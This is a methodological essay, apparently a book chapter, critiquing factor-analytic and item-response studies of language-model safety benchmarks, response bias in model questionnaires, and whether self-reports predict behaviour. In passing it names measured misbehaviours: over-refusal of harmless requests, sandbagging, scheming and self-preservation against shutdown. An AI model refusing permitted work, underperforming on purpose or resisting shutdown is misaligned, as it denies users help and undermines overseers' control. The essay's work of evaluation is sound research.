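Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 5,255 prompts to 192 language models, although some models didn't complete every benchmark. Each answer scored 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal of a harmful request, and 0 otherwise. The researchers analysed these scores with the *two-parameter logistic model* (2PL), a form of item response theory:

P(score of 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

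Here θ is the respondent's position on the latent variable. The item's difficulty, b, is the position at which a respondent has a 50 per cent chance of scoring 1. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises around b. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, respondents at 0, 1 and 2 score 1 with probabilities of 12, 50 and 88 per cent. With a discrimination of .5, the probabilities would be 38, 50 and 62 per cent, and the item would distinguish much less well between respondents. Discrimination is the counterpart of a loading. For a normally distributed latent variable, a discrimination of 1.7 corresponds to a loading of about .71 on the tendency behind a yes/no answer.

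A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because their estimates of discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. But discriminations are hard to estimate with fewer than 200 respondents. If an item happens to separate the stricter models from the laxer ones perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. They therefore added a prior that favours moderate values, and tested it by splitting the models randomly in half. The 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept 68 per cent of their discrimination in the other half with the prior, compared with 28 per cent without it.

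2PL scores usually rank models in much the same order as pass rates. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the 2PL separately to six safety benchmarks and found rank correlations of at least .97 between 2PL scores and pass rates. The two measures differ most near the top of the scale. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95 per cent of the items, but their 2PL scores (θ) ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Those gaps depend on the few items that each model failed, so they are less certain than their size suggests.

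### From 5,067 items to eight scores

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items that had no answers or on which every model scored the same, leaving 5,067. The last column below shows the factor each benchmark eventually loaded on.

| Benchmark | Items | Rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
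| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering benign requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
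| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |

Only 134 models had a valid score on every item. With so many more items than models, the covariance matrix of all the items would have been singular, so the researchers worked in two stages. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight θ scores, and then factor-analysed those scores across the 134 models. The factor analysis used *minimum-residual* extraction, which sets the loadings so that the implied correlations are as close as possible to the observed ones, and a rotation that lets the factors correlate.

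They point out that this design amounts to one large IRT model in which each item depends only on its own benchmark's latent variable and the eight latent variables correlate freely. Errors in the θ scores pull the second-stage correlations towards zero, but not by much when each score summarises at least 200 items. Items that depend on two dispositions would be a more serious problem. For example, a model could refuse a harmful request with a false premise because of either its caution or its factual knowledge. The benchmark's score would then combine the two dispositions, and the second stage couldn't separate them.

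### One factor, two or three

An exploratory model with k factors and p scores has [(p − k)² − (p + k)]/2 degrees of freedom. For eight scores the published results are:

| Factors | df | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 47% | RMSEA .32 |
| 2 | 13 | 69% | CFI .88 |
| 3 | 7 | 77% | CFI .97 |

Under the standard formula, an RMSEA of .32 with 20 df and 134 models implies a chi-square of .32² × 20 × 133 + 20, or about 292. The estimated misfit is about 2.05, about 40 times the .05 in the deference example.

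Sampling error can't produce a figure like that, since a correct factor model would have an RMSEA above .07 only one time in twenty. Similarity between related AI models can't easily produce it either. The 192 AI models come from 36 developers, and 36 of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If models from the same developer correlated at .5 on every benchmark, the design effect would be about 4.4, and a correct one-factor model would average a chi-square of about 90. Very strong loadings can also give a bad RMSEA when the misfit is harmless, but a factor that explains 47 per cent of the variance doesn't have such loadings throughout. The misfit comes from Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, which correlate at .52 and share a factor that is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. A single factor that mostly describes refusals would imply that the two benchmarks hardly correlate.

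Adding a third factor cuts the two-factor model's misfit by about three quarters, as measured by the CFI. The RMSEA improves with every added factor but stays above .06 even with four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the small number of scores. They are partly right, because with 7 degrees of freedom and 134 independent AI models, even a correct three-factor model would exceed the .06 cutoff about one time in six.

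Parallel analysis kept three factors in its minimum-residual version and two in its principal-components version. The results differ because the two versions put different values on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, which changes the eigenvalues that are compared with those from random data. The principal-components version leaves the 1s on the diagonal, so it counts variance that belongs to a single benchmark. The minimum-residual version replaces each 1 with the share of variance that the benchmark has in common with the rest. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at .5 with each other and not at all with the other six. With 1s on the diagonal, the pair produces an eigenvalue of 1.5, compared with 1 for unrelated scores. With .5 on the diagonal, it produces 1, compared with 0. (Both comparisons leave out sampling noise.) A factor that rests on just two benchmarks therefore tends to stand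 out more clearly in the minimum-residual version.

As a further check, the researchers dropped the two-stage design and fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the answers, letting every item depend on every dimension. They used the 5,055 items that still varied among the 134 AI models. To compare the IRT models, they repeatedly estimated the item parameters from four fifths of the AI models and calculated the probability of the remaining fifth's answers. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, so values nearer zero are better. The log-likelihood per answer reflects the typical probability that an IRT model assigned to the answer that occurred.

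| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

The gain is 14,718 from a second dimension, 6,794 from a third and 2,286 from a fourth. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines the fit to all the data with a penalty for each parameter, favours two dimensions by a small margin. Lower values are better. A third dimension needs about 5,050 more loadings, and the penalty for each is the logarithm of the sample size, ln(134) or 4.9. These penalties raise the BIC by about 24,750, while the better fit lowers it by 22,594.

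If the researchers had used the 677,370 answers as the sample size instead of the 134 models, the BIC penalty would have been 13.4 per loading and a single dimension would have had the best BIC, reversing the result. They were right to count models, since the models are the respondents. The held-out test is less sensitive to such choices, but it split the data by model rather than by developer, so some of its gains may come from traits shared by models from the same developer.

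Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the benchmarks with three factors but treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. That seems fair, because every criterion they report rejects a single factor, but whether a third is needed depends on which one is used.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at .89, so they rank models in much the same order. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard scores (−.67 to −.77). Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. One would expect this if each model refused any request that looked more dangerous than some threshold, and the models differed mainly in their thresholds. The researchers call the factor refusal strictness rather than safety, which is sensible because a very strict model isn't necessarily a good one.

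One factor can have loadings of .9 on two benchmarks and −.7 on a third, so the negative correlations are not in themselves evidence against a single factor. If an analyst multiplies the OR-Bench-Hard scores by −1, their correlations and loading change sign, but the chi-square and the RMSEA stay the same. The evidence against one factor comes from the benchmarks that refusal strictness doesn't explain.

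However, the sign matters a great deal when averaging the scores. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −.18, so their plain average largely cancels out what they have in common. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation to .78. When the researchers tried to reproduce each composite's ranking of models from only 25 well-chosen items, the rank correlation was .79 for the plain average and .96 for the reversed one. The reversed composite is a much better measure, but it measures strictness, so maximising it would train a model to refuse harmless requests.

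Over-refusal may also depend on how well a model understands what the user wants. The research institute Ai2 analysed the WildJailbreak benchmark, which mixes harmful and benign prompts, and found that performance on the harmful prompts was more closely associated with safety, and performance on the benign ones with general reasoning. An average score over the whole benchmark therefore combines safety with general reasoning.

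The other two factors are harder to interpret because each rests on only two benchmarks. Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at .65 and with truthfulness at .01. However, AHB, a refusal benchmark, correlates with TruthfulQA at −.56, which two unrelated factors can't explain unless at least one of the benchmarks also loads on the other's factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings, not validated constructs.

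### A general alignment factor in 24 models

Petrova and Burden tested how models behave when good behaviour has a downside. In one of their 904 scenarios, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that WeWork lost money too, and if it objects again, the user mentions having raised $2 million before. A model passes if it keeps saying that the business has a fundamental problem. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, scheming and corrigibility (accepting human correction and control). Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

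The researchers tested 24 models from nine developers and ran a principal component analysis on the table of 24 models by 37 behaviours, after removing 27 scenarios on which every model scored the same. Their results look impressive:

- 95.3 per cent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the mean was .54.
- Cronbach's alpha was .978.
- The first component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance and the second 7.8 per cent.
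- In parallel analysis, only the first eigenvalue (22.28) beat the threshold from random data (5.34).

They treat the agreement among these figures as a sign that the structure is robust, but the figures are not independent. A mean correlation of .54 among 37 variables guarantees that the first component explains at least 55 per cent of the variance and that alpha is .98, whatever the pattern of correlations. Alpha is especially uninformative with so many behaviours. If 18 of them reflected one disposition and 19 another, with correlations of .7 within each group and zero between the groups, alpha would still be .95.

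Petrova and Burden report no RMSEA or CFI, and they couldn't have calculated either with maximum likelihood, because they have fewer models (24) than behaviours (37) and the correlation matrix is therefore singular. Its rank, the number of independent patterns in it, is at most one less than the number of models, so at least 14 of its 37 eigenvalues are zero. In this sample, the scores on 23 behaviours would normally be enough to calculate the other 14 exactly. The same would be true of random numbers, so this has nothing to do with alignment.

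The low rank also makes large components more likely. The eigenvalues must add up to 37, but only 23 of them can be nonzero, so those 23 average 1.6 instead of 1. Random data can therefore produce a first eigenvalue of 5.34, or 14 per cent of the variance. The observed 60 per cent is far above this, so the models clearly differ along one broad dimension. However, the analysis can't show that one dimension is enough. The second eigenvalue is about 2.9, and with 24 models chance alone could produce one almost as large from the variance left after the first component.

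The researchers could have run a cruder test by averaging the behaviours within each of the six categories and fitting a one-factor model to the six scores, with 9 degrees of freedom. But with 24 AI models, a correct factor model would have an RMSEA of about .20 or more one time in twenty, so the test would have detected only gross misfit.

The behaviours that fit the general factor worst are not necessarily separate dispositions. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) has a loading of only .23, but its average score was 4.83 out of 5, and a behaviour on which nearly every model is close to perfect can't correlate strongly with anything. Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −.11. Petrova and Burden suggest a tension between it and general alignment, and say that models high on the general factor show less self-preserving behaviour. But under their scoring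 guide, a model that supports keeping a kill switch gets a 5 on self-preservation, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models accept shutdown slightly *less* readily. With 24 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .21, so a loading of −.11 is no evidence of a tension in either direction.

Among the 19 models with both scores, the general factor correlated at .72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on ability benchmarks. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, controlling for capability would lower the mean correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36. The true reduction could be much smaller or larger, because the 95 per cent interval for the .72 correlation is about .40 to .88.

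### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' data are more alike than their conclusions. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is over-refusal, and the mean correlation among the 37 was .54. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a slightly higher mean correlation, .57, among five of their harm benchmarks. If they had analysed only those five, the first component would have explained at least 66 per cent of the variance, and they too could have reported a general safety factor.

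Both studies treat a higher score as better, but they score responses differently. A model scores higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering and on HarmBench by refusing, so the trade-off between the two appears as a negative correlation. Petrova and Burden's judge gave a 5 only to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, so a needlessly strict answer and a recklessly compliant one could both lose points on the same scale. Correlations between the scores can't then show that the models fail in opposite ways.

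A narrower choice of items can also favour a single factor. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested only whether models refused 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. They concluded that safety is primarily one-dimensional because the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. On a second set of prompts the ratio was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline. Their 61 respondents were 16 models run at up to four temperature settings each, so the effective sample was probably closer to 16 than to 61.

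Even refusal may not be a single disposition. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench items. They compared one-dimensional IRT models with a model that had separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-factor model gave the held-out answers a typical probability of 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the best one-dimensional model. Much of the difference comes from the copyright items, where the result may depend more on what an AI model has memorised than on its disposition to refuse.

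Without the copyright items, a two-factor model still predicted better than a one-factor model in all five random splits of the data, but the typical probability rose only from 74.6 to 75.7 per cent. In the three-factor model, the factors for direct and embedded requests correlated at .79. An evaluator who wants a rough ranking of AI models could reasonably combine these two factors, but should keep them separate if worried about users hiding harmful requests in long documents.

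The number of models limited what each study could find. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* had 134 models and eight scores, which is enough to reject a badly wrong one-factor model. *Pressure Reveals Character* had fewer models than behaviours, so it could show a strong first dimension but could not rule out a second. Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. With seven models, the ability to recognise harmless activity as harmless correlated at −.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, which looked like the trade-off between caution and over-refusal. With 18 models, the correlation was .02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter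 of the sets had a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

Wang and colleagues then ran a parallel analysis on the 18 models. It retained no factors, and they did not claim a latent safety factor, but 18 models are too few to show that none exists. A safety test can also fail to measure a disposition. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm but is too incompetent to succeed looks safe. The model that scored safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that also labelled 96 per cent of harmless records as unsafe.

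Finally, the factors may partly reflect the scoring. Petrova and Burden used a single judge, Claude, and found one factor. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters on 50 conversations (r = .84), but it often gave different reasons, and agreement on which specific faults a response contained was very low (.11, where 1 is perfect). A judge that can't reliably tell the faults apart may be scoring a general impression, such as how careful or considerate a model sounds. If that impression had a loading of .5 on every behaviour, it would add .25 to every correlation, nearly half of the observed .54. Judges from OpenAI and Google ranked the responses similarly, which is good evidence that Claude wasn't favouring its own family, but all three judges could still share a general impression.

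In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, each of the three factors groups benchmarks that are scored the same way. Language models judged the answers to all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, a search for set phrases scored both contextual-harm benchmarks, and a specialised model scored both truthfulness benchmarks. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are on different factors from HarmBench, although all three reward refusals of harmful requests. A phrase search might count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, which would inflate the scores of a model with that habit on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

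The match could be a coincidence, as there are only eight benchmarks. The researchers kept the models' answers, so they could use a language model to rescore AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer and repeat the factor analysis. If both benchmarks moved to the refusal factor, the old grouping would have come from the scoring methods rather than from the models' behaviour.

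## 2026: whether a fitted factor is a disposition

One factor can fit a battery well without a disposition being the cause. Differences in size between the AI models or a shared scoring method, among other causes, can produce the same correlations.

### Other causes of the same correlations

Two statistical models are *equivalent* if they imply the same set of covariance matrices. They have the same chi-square, RMSEA and CFI in every sample, so adding respondents can't help an evaluator choose between them. In *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis* (1993), MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues found that the models in published studies routinely had equivalents, which researchers almost always ignored.

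Suppose the fact and flattery factors in the deference battery correlate at .4. At least three explanations would fit equally well:

- A general tendency to defer produces both factors, with a loading of .63 on each (.63 × .63 = .4).
- Deference on facts makes a system more likely to flatter, with a coefficient of .4.
- Flattery makes a system more likely to defer on facts, with a coefficient of .4.

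All three explanations imply the same correlations between items and have the same degrees of freedom, but only the first contains a general disposition. If a developer directly reduced flattery by one standard deviation, deference on facts would fall by .4 standard deviations under the third explanation and stay the same under the other two.

The habits may also affect one another, with no latent variable behind them. For example, training a system to accept a user's wrong sum could make it slightly readier to accept a false date. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed such a network to explain general intelligence. If all eight deference items have loadings of .7, every pair correlates at .49. A network produces the same correlations if every pair is directly linked, with a partial correlation (the correlation that remains when the other six items are held constant) of .49/(1 + 6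 × .49), or about .12.

Godfrey Thomson had put forward another alternative in 1916, in reply to Spearman. Imagine a large pool of small, unrelated habits, and suppose that item i draws on a random share pᵢ of them. Two items then have a share pᵢpⱼ of the pool in common, and they correlate at

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

This is the one-factor equation with √p as the loading. Items that draw on 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent of the pool have the same correlations as items with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 on a single disposition. If the items sample a pool in this way, the total score is a composite of many habits. It may still predict how a system will behave on similar prompts, but there is no single property behind it for a developer to find.

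A good fit is also weak evidence if the model would have fitted almost any data. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the Complexity of Item Response Theory Models*, fitted several models to 1,000 random datasets drawn evenly from the whole range of possible data. An exploratory factor model and a bifactor model tended strongly to fit any dataset. Two other models with the same number of parameters did not, and neither did a one-dimensional model with one more parameter.

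Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to measure a model's flexibility. The one-dimensional model's extra parameters allowed for guessing, but they couldn't reproduce separate clusters of items. The specific factors of a bifactor model can absorb almost any cluster that the general factor misses. Similarly, the correlated bifactor model of the leaderboard fitted well even with shuffled labels.

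### What validity requires

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results, which no fit statistic can show by itself. They thought psychologists had spent too much effort on correlations between tests and too little on how an attribute produces an answer.

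By this standard, a deference battery whose items form a network isn't a valid measure of a disposition to defer, however well one factor fits, because no such disposition exists. If a habit of agreeing causes the answers, the battery does measure a real attribute, but that attribute is the habit rather than deference.

Fit statistics can still refute a hypothesis. If the tetrad products differ by more than chance allows, the one-factor model fails, and so do all equivalent models. One example is the single-factor model for eight safety benchmarks, which had an RMSEA of .32. But a refutation depends on the model's other assumptions. A battery with two nearly identical prompts will fail the test even though a disposition may well produce most of the answers.

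### How a habit of agreeing can pass for a factor

Suppose an evaluator asks AI models to rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "I accept a user's correction even when I was right" and "I praise any work that a user is proud of". A deferential model agrees with both, but so does a model that tends to agree with any statement.

A reversed statement can distinguish the two kinds of model, because only the second would also agree that it keeps to a correct answer when a user objects. Psychologists call a statement *forward-keyed* if agreement indicates more of the trait and *reverse-keyed* if it indicates less. Before the analysis, they rescore reverse-keyed statements, here by subtracting each rating from 6, so that a high score always means more deference.

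Let θ be a model's disposition and b its tendency to choose high ratings, and assume that the two are unrelated. A forward item measures θ + b plus noise. After rescoring, a reversed item measures θ − b plus noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, and θ and b have a combined variance of 1, the items correlate as follows:

| Source of the differences between models | Two forward items | One forward and one reversed item, after rescoring |
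|---|---|---|
| Disposition only | .50 | .50 |
| Half disposition, half habit of agreeing | .50 | 0 |
| Habit of agreeing only | .50 | −.50 |

With forward items alone, the evaluator can't distinguish the three cases, because one factor with loadings of .71 fits each perfectly, no matter how many items or models the evaluator adds.

Reversed items don't necessarily make the fit worse, though. In the last row, one factor still fits perfectly, and the problem shows only in the signs of the loadings, which are .71 on the forward items and −.71 on the reversed ones. In the middle row, one factor doesn't fit, but two unrelated factors do, one for each direction of wording. An evaluator could easily mistake these for two dispositions. Something similar may have happened with the GPT models that Peereboom and colleagues tested, where the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items.

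### Response bias in 56 language models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used oppositely keyed items to estimate how much of the difference between language models comes from traits and how much from such habits. For respondent i and item j, they write the answer as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

The midpoint of the scale is m, and kⱼ is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The *response bias* bᵢ shifts every answer the same way, whatever the item is about. A respondent's average rating is therefore θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reversed items, before any rescoring. Adding m to half the difference between these averages (forward minus reversed) estimates the trait θ, and subtracting m from half their sum estimates the bias b. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a model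 that averages 4.5 on forward items and 3.5 on reversed ones has a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 1.

The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign, so the covariance of the averages across respondents is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. If the averages correlate at ρ, the share of the variance due to bias is approximately

share due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

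The panel had 46 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a fresh conversation at a temperature of zero. The main questionnaire has 300 items on the Big Five personality traits, with 40 to 60 per cent of each trait's items reversed. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same questions.

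| Respondents | Correlation of forward and reversed averages, across the five traits | Share of variance due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −.69 to −.82 | 9% to 16% |
| Language models | +.61 to +.81 | 81% to 90% |

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to between .55 and .74, and the share due to bias is still about 78 to 87 per cent.

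The researchers added 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, for which they had data from 1,507 people. Behavioural tasks can have reversed items too. For example, the riskier of two lotteries can be option A in some questions and option B in others, so that a taste for risk and a preference for the letter B lead to different choices.

Across all 29 instruments, the average correlation between a scale's items depended almost entirely on the proportion of reversed items when language models answered. The correlation between these two quantities was −.95 for models, compared with −.41 for people. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced scales the average correlation was near zero, and on one behavioural task alpha fell to −.52. The relation held under ten ways of presenting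 the questions, with correlations from −.83 to −.95.

Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a shared eagerness to agree doesn't explain the bias. The bias was also fairly stable within each model, at least among instruments of the same type. A stable preference for high numbers is arguably a kind of disposition, but it isn't the one a neuroticism scale is meant to measure.

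Most models in the panel are openly available and modest in size, so the figure of 81 to 90 per cent mainly describes them. Among these, larger models had only slightly less bias. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias matched the median person's. There were only ten proprietary models, too few to estimate the share separately for them.

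The equation also counts some sensible answers as bias. A chatbot that has never been to a party may disagree both that it likes parties and that it avoids them, because neither statement applies. The equation records this as a tendency to say no, although the chatbot responded to the content. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that questions written for people may not be valid for language models. That leaves open whether a questionnaire about things chatbots do would work better.

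### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026) built such a questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*. It has 240 statements about how an AI model treats its users, such as whether it gives more background than they asked for. About half of the statements are reversed. Another 60 items describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 families, 30 times each.

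Exploratory factor analysis of the first 15 runs gave five factors, which Contreras named Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness and Verbosity. The number was a judgement. Parallel analysis, the method in the preregistered plan, suggested 19 factors, and Contreras chose five because they were easier to interpret and replicated better. A hundred statements loaded clearly enough to keep. Runs 16 to 30 then served for the confirmatory analysis, with these results:

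| Statistic | Preregistered criterion | Confirmatory factor analysis | Exploratory SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .08 | .079 | .072 |
| CFI | above .90 | .528 | .646 |
| TLI | above .90 | .518 | .605 |

The plan also required an SRMR below .08, but Contreras didn't compute it. *Exploratory structural equation modelling* is looser than CFA because it lets every item load on every factor. Contreras adopted it after the CFA had missed two of its criteria, and the exploratory model missed the same two.

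The RMSEA and TLI together imply that the baseline model, which has no factors, has an RMSEA of only about .115. The low CFI and TLI are therefore partly due to weak correlations between the items. But the fitted model's RMSEA of .079 is little evidence of good fit either, because it is not far below the baseline's.

### What the rows were

Each half of the analysis had 375 rows, from 15 runs of each of 25 models. Every item went into a fresh conversation, so the factors can come only from differences among the 25 models. The repeated runs add noise to each item, but they also keep the covariance matrix of the 100 items from being singular.

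Contreras gave each row a weight of 1/15 and described the effective sample as 25. This is the right number of respondents, but equal weights can change only the N used in the tests, not the correlations or loadings. If the program counted all 375 rows, and runs of the same model correlated at about .4 on each item, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × .16, or 3.24. Even a correct factor model would then have an RMSEA of about .077. This calculation is rough because there are so few models, but it suggests that the reported RMSEA of .079 is weak evidence on whether five factors are right.

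Contreras concedes that the global fit indices fall short and relies instead on *Tucker's congruence coefficient*. This coefficient measures how similar two sets of loadings are and equals 1 if they are proportional. The five factors from the first half of the runs matched those from the second half with coefficients of at least .957, above the usual standard of .95. When Contreras averaged each model's runs and repeated the analysis, the coefficients were at least .990.

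Both checks use the same 25 models. If 25 models had unrelated averages on 240 items, about 1,400 of the 28,680 item pairs would still correlate beyond ±.40 by chance. Those correlations would appear in both halves of the runs, so the halves could agree closely on factors that another 25 models wouldn't have. High congruence therefore shows that the models' self-descriptions are consistent across runs, but not that the factors would reappear in other models.

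Contreras came closer to answering the question by leaving out one family of models at a time. In 13 of the 17 analyses, every factor kept a congruence of at least .90 with the original. Without OpenAI's four models, however, Verbosity's congruence fell to .61. Contreras therefore doesn't claim that the five factors are independent of this set of models.

The final scales also have a problem with response bias, even though the original item pool was balanced. The scoring key counts only disagreement towards Responsiveness (29 statements) and Deference (26), and only agreement towards Guardedness (16) and Boldness (10). None of these four scales can therefore separate the named trait from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

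Some items in the same scale are nearly opposites. A model that scores high on Responsiveness denies both that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly as stated. The three largest correlations between scales have the signs that a habit of agreeing would produce. Responsiveness and Deference, which both count disagreement, correlate at .43. Boldness and Guardedness count agreement. Boldness correlates with Responsiveness at −.63, and Guardedness with Deference at −.64. The remaining correlations are weak, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain all the results.

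The same 25 models also took a standard 44-item personality questionnaire. Alpha was .932 for the forward-keyed extraversion items but .167 when the reversed items were included.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

To test whether the scales predict behaviour, Contreras collected ratings of the models' responses to compare with their scale scores. The 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 responses. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on the five factors, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses.

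Human and AI ratings of the models correlated at .51 on average. The self-reports correlated at .13 with the AI judges and at .09 with people. Human ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them, so Contreras also estimated what the correlations would be without measurement error:

| Scale | Reliability of the human ratings | Correlation with self-report | Corrected for measurement error |
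|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | .31 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .50 | .10 | .14 |
| Guardedness | .62 | about −.14 | −.18 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .40 | .71 |

Self-reports of verbosity, the apparent exception, correlated at only .12 with the number of words the models wrote. With 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, and a moderate relation could easily exist on any single scale. The average correlation of .09 is more informative, because its 95 per cent interval runs only from −.07 to .18.

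For Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges but at only .18 with people, although the judges and people correlated at .59 with each other. An earlier version of the study gave the correlation between self-reports and people as .04. It rose after Contreras corrected a scoring error that had counted 11 of the 29 items in the wrong direction.

If one latent variable explained all three measures, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. With loadings a for self-report, c for the judges and h for people, self-report would correlate with people at ah. The product of the other two correlations, ac × ch, equals ah × c². Since c² can't exceed 1, ah should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The earlier figure of .04 was low enough to reject a single latent variable. The corrected figure of .18 is also below the limit, but the shortfall could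 be due to chance.

It remains plausible that AI judges' ratings and self-reports reflect the same idea of how a good assistant sounds. The correlation between them didn't fall when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so any shared standard must depend on subtler features. An evaluator who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought that Responsiveness worked well.

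In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched self-descriptions to behaviour more closely. They reworded statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a chatbot gives. From each of 155 statements, they generated 16 situations in which a user has to choose between two actions, one of which follows the statement. In one situation, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their work schedule or savings.

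After three people had checked each situation, 2,262 remained. Ten people chose the action they preferred in each, and 25 language models gave advice in their own words. The models were instructed to commit to one action, and an AI judge recorded which one they recommended.

For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only situations where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, so that no answer was obviously right. All 25 models' self-reports fell in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

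That contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the midpoint of a rating scale and a rate of 50 per cent aren't comparable. The rate depends on how tempting the situations make the impulsive option. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice, which is stronger evidence. Each situation came from one of the statements, so a difference in subject matter probably doesn't explain this result. However, advising a user to book a trip isn't the same as acting impulsively, and a model that gives this advice might be cautious when it acts for itself.

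Both studies show that a model's account of itself is a poor predictor of its behaviour, though neither shows that the models lack dispositions. The deference battery avoids the weakness of self-reports by recording behaviour directly, but a shared response habit or a biased judge could still affect scores across its items.

### Evidence that would separate a disposition from an artifact

Reversed items are the easiest addition, and they work in behavioural tests as well as in questionnaires. In the deference battery, praise for the weak poem may come from deference or from a habit of praising everything. To separate the two, the evaluator could add a user who is ashamed of a good poem. A deferential system would criticise the poem, while one that praises everything would praise it. Similarly, some of the users who dispute a sum should be right, because otherwise a system that never changes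 its answer would seem to be standing firm for good reason.

An evaluator can also measure the same disposition by several methods, such as ratings, multiple-choice questions and graded conversations. Campbell and Fiske proposed this approach in 1959. Scores for one trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. Contreras' questionnaire fails even the weaker test that scores for the same subject correlate positively across methods. Its rated statements and four-option situations were supposed to cover the same 12 subjects, but their scores on matching subjects correlated at −.07 on average.

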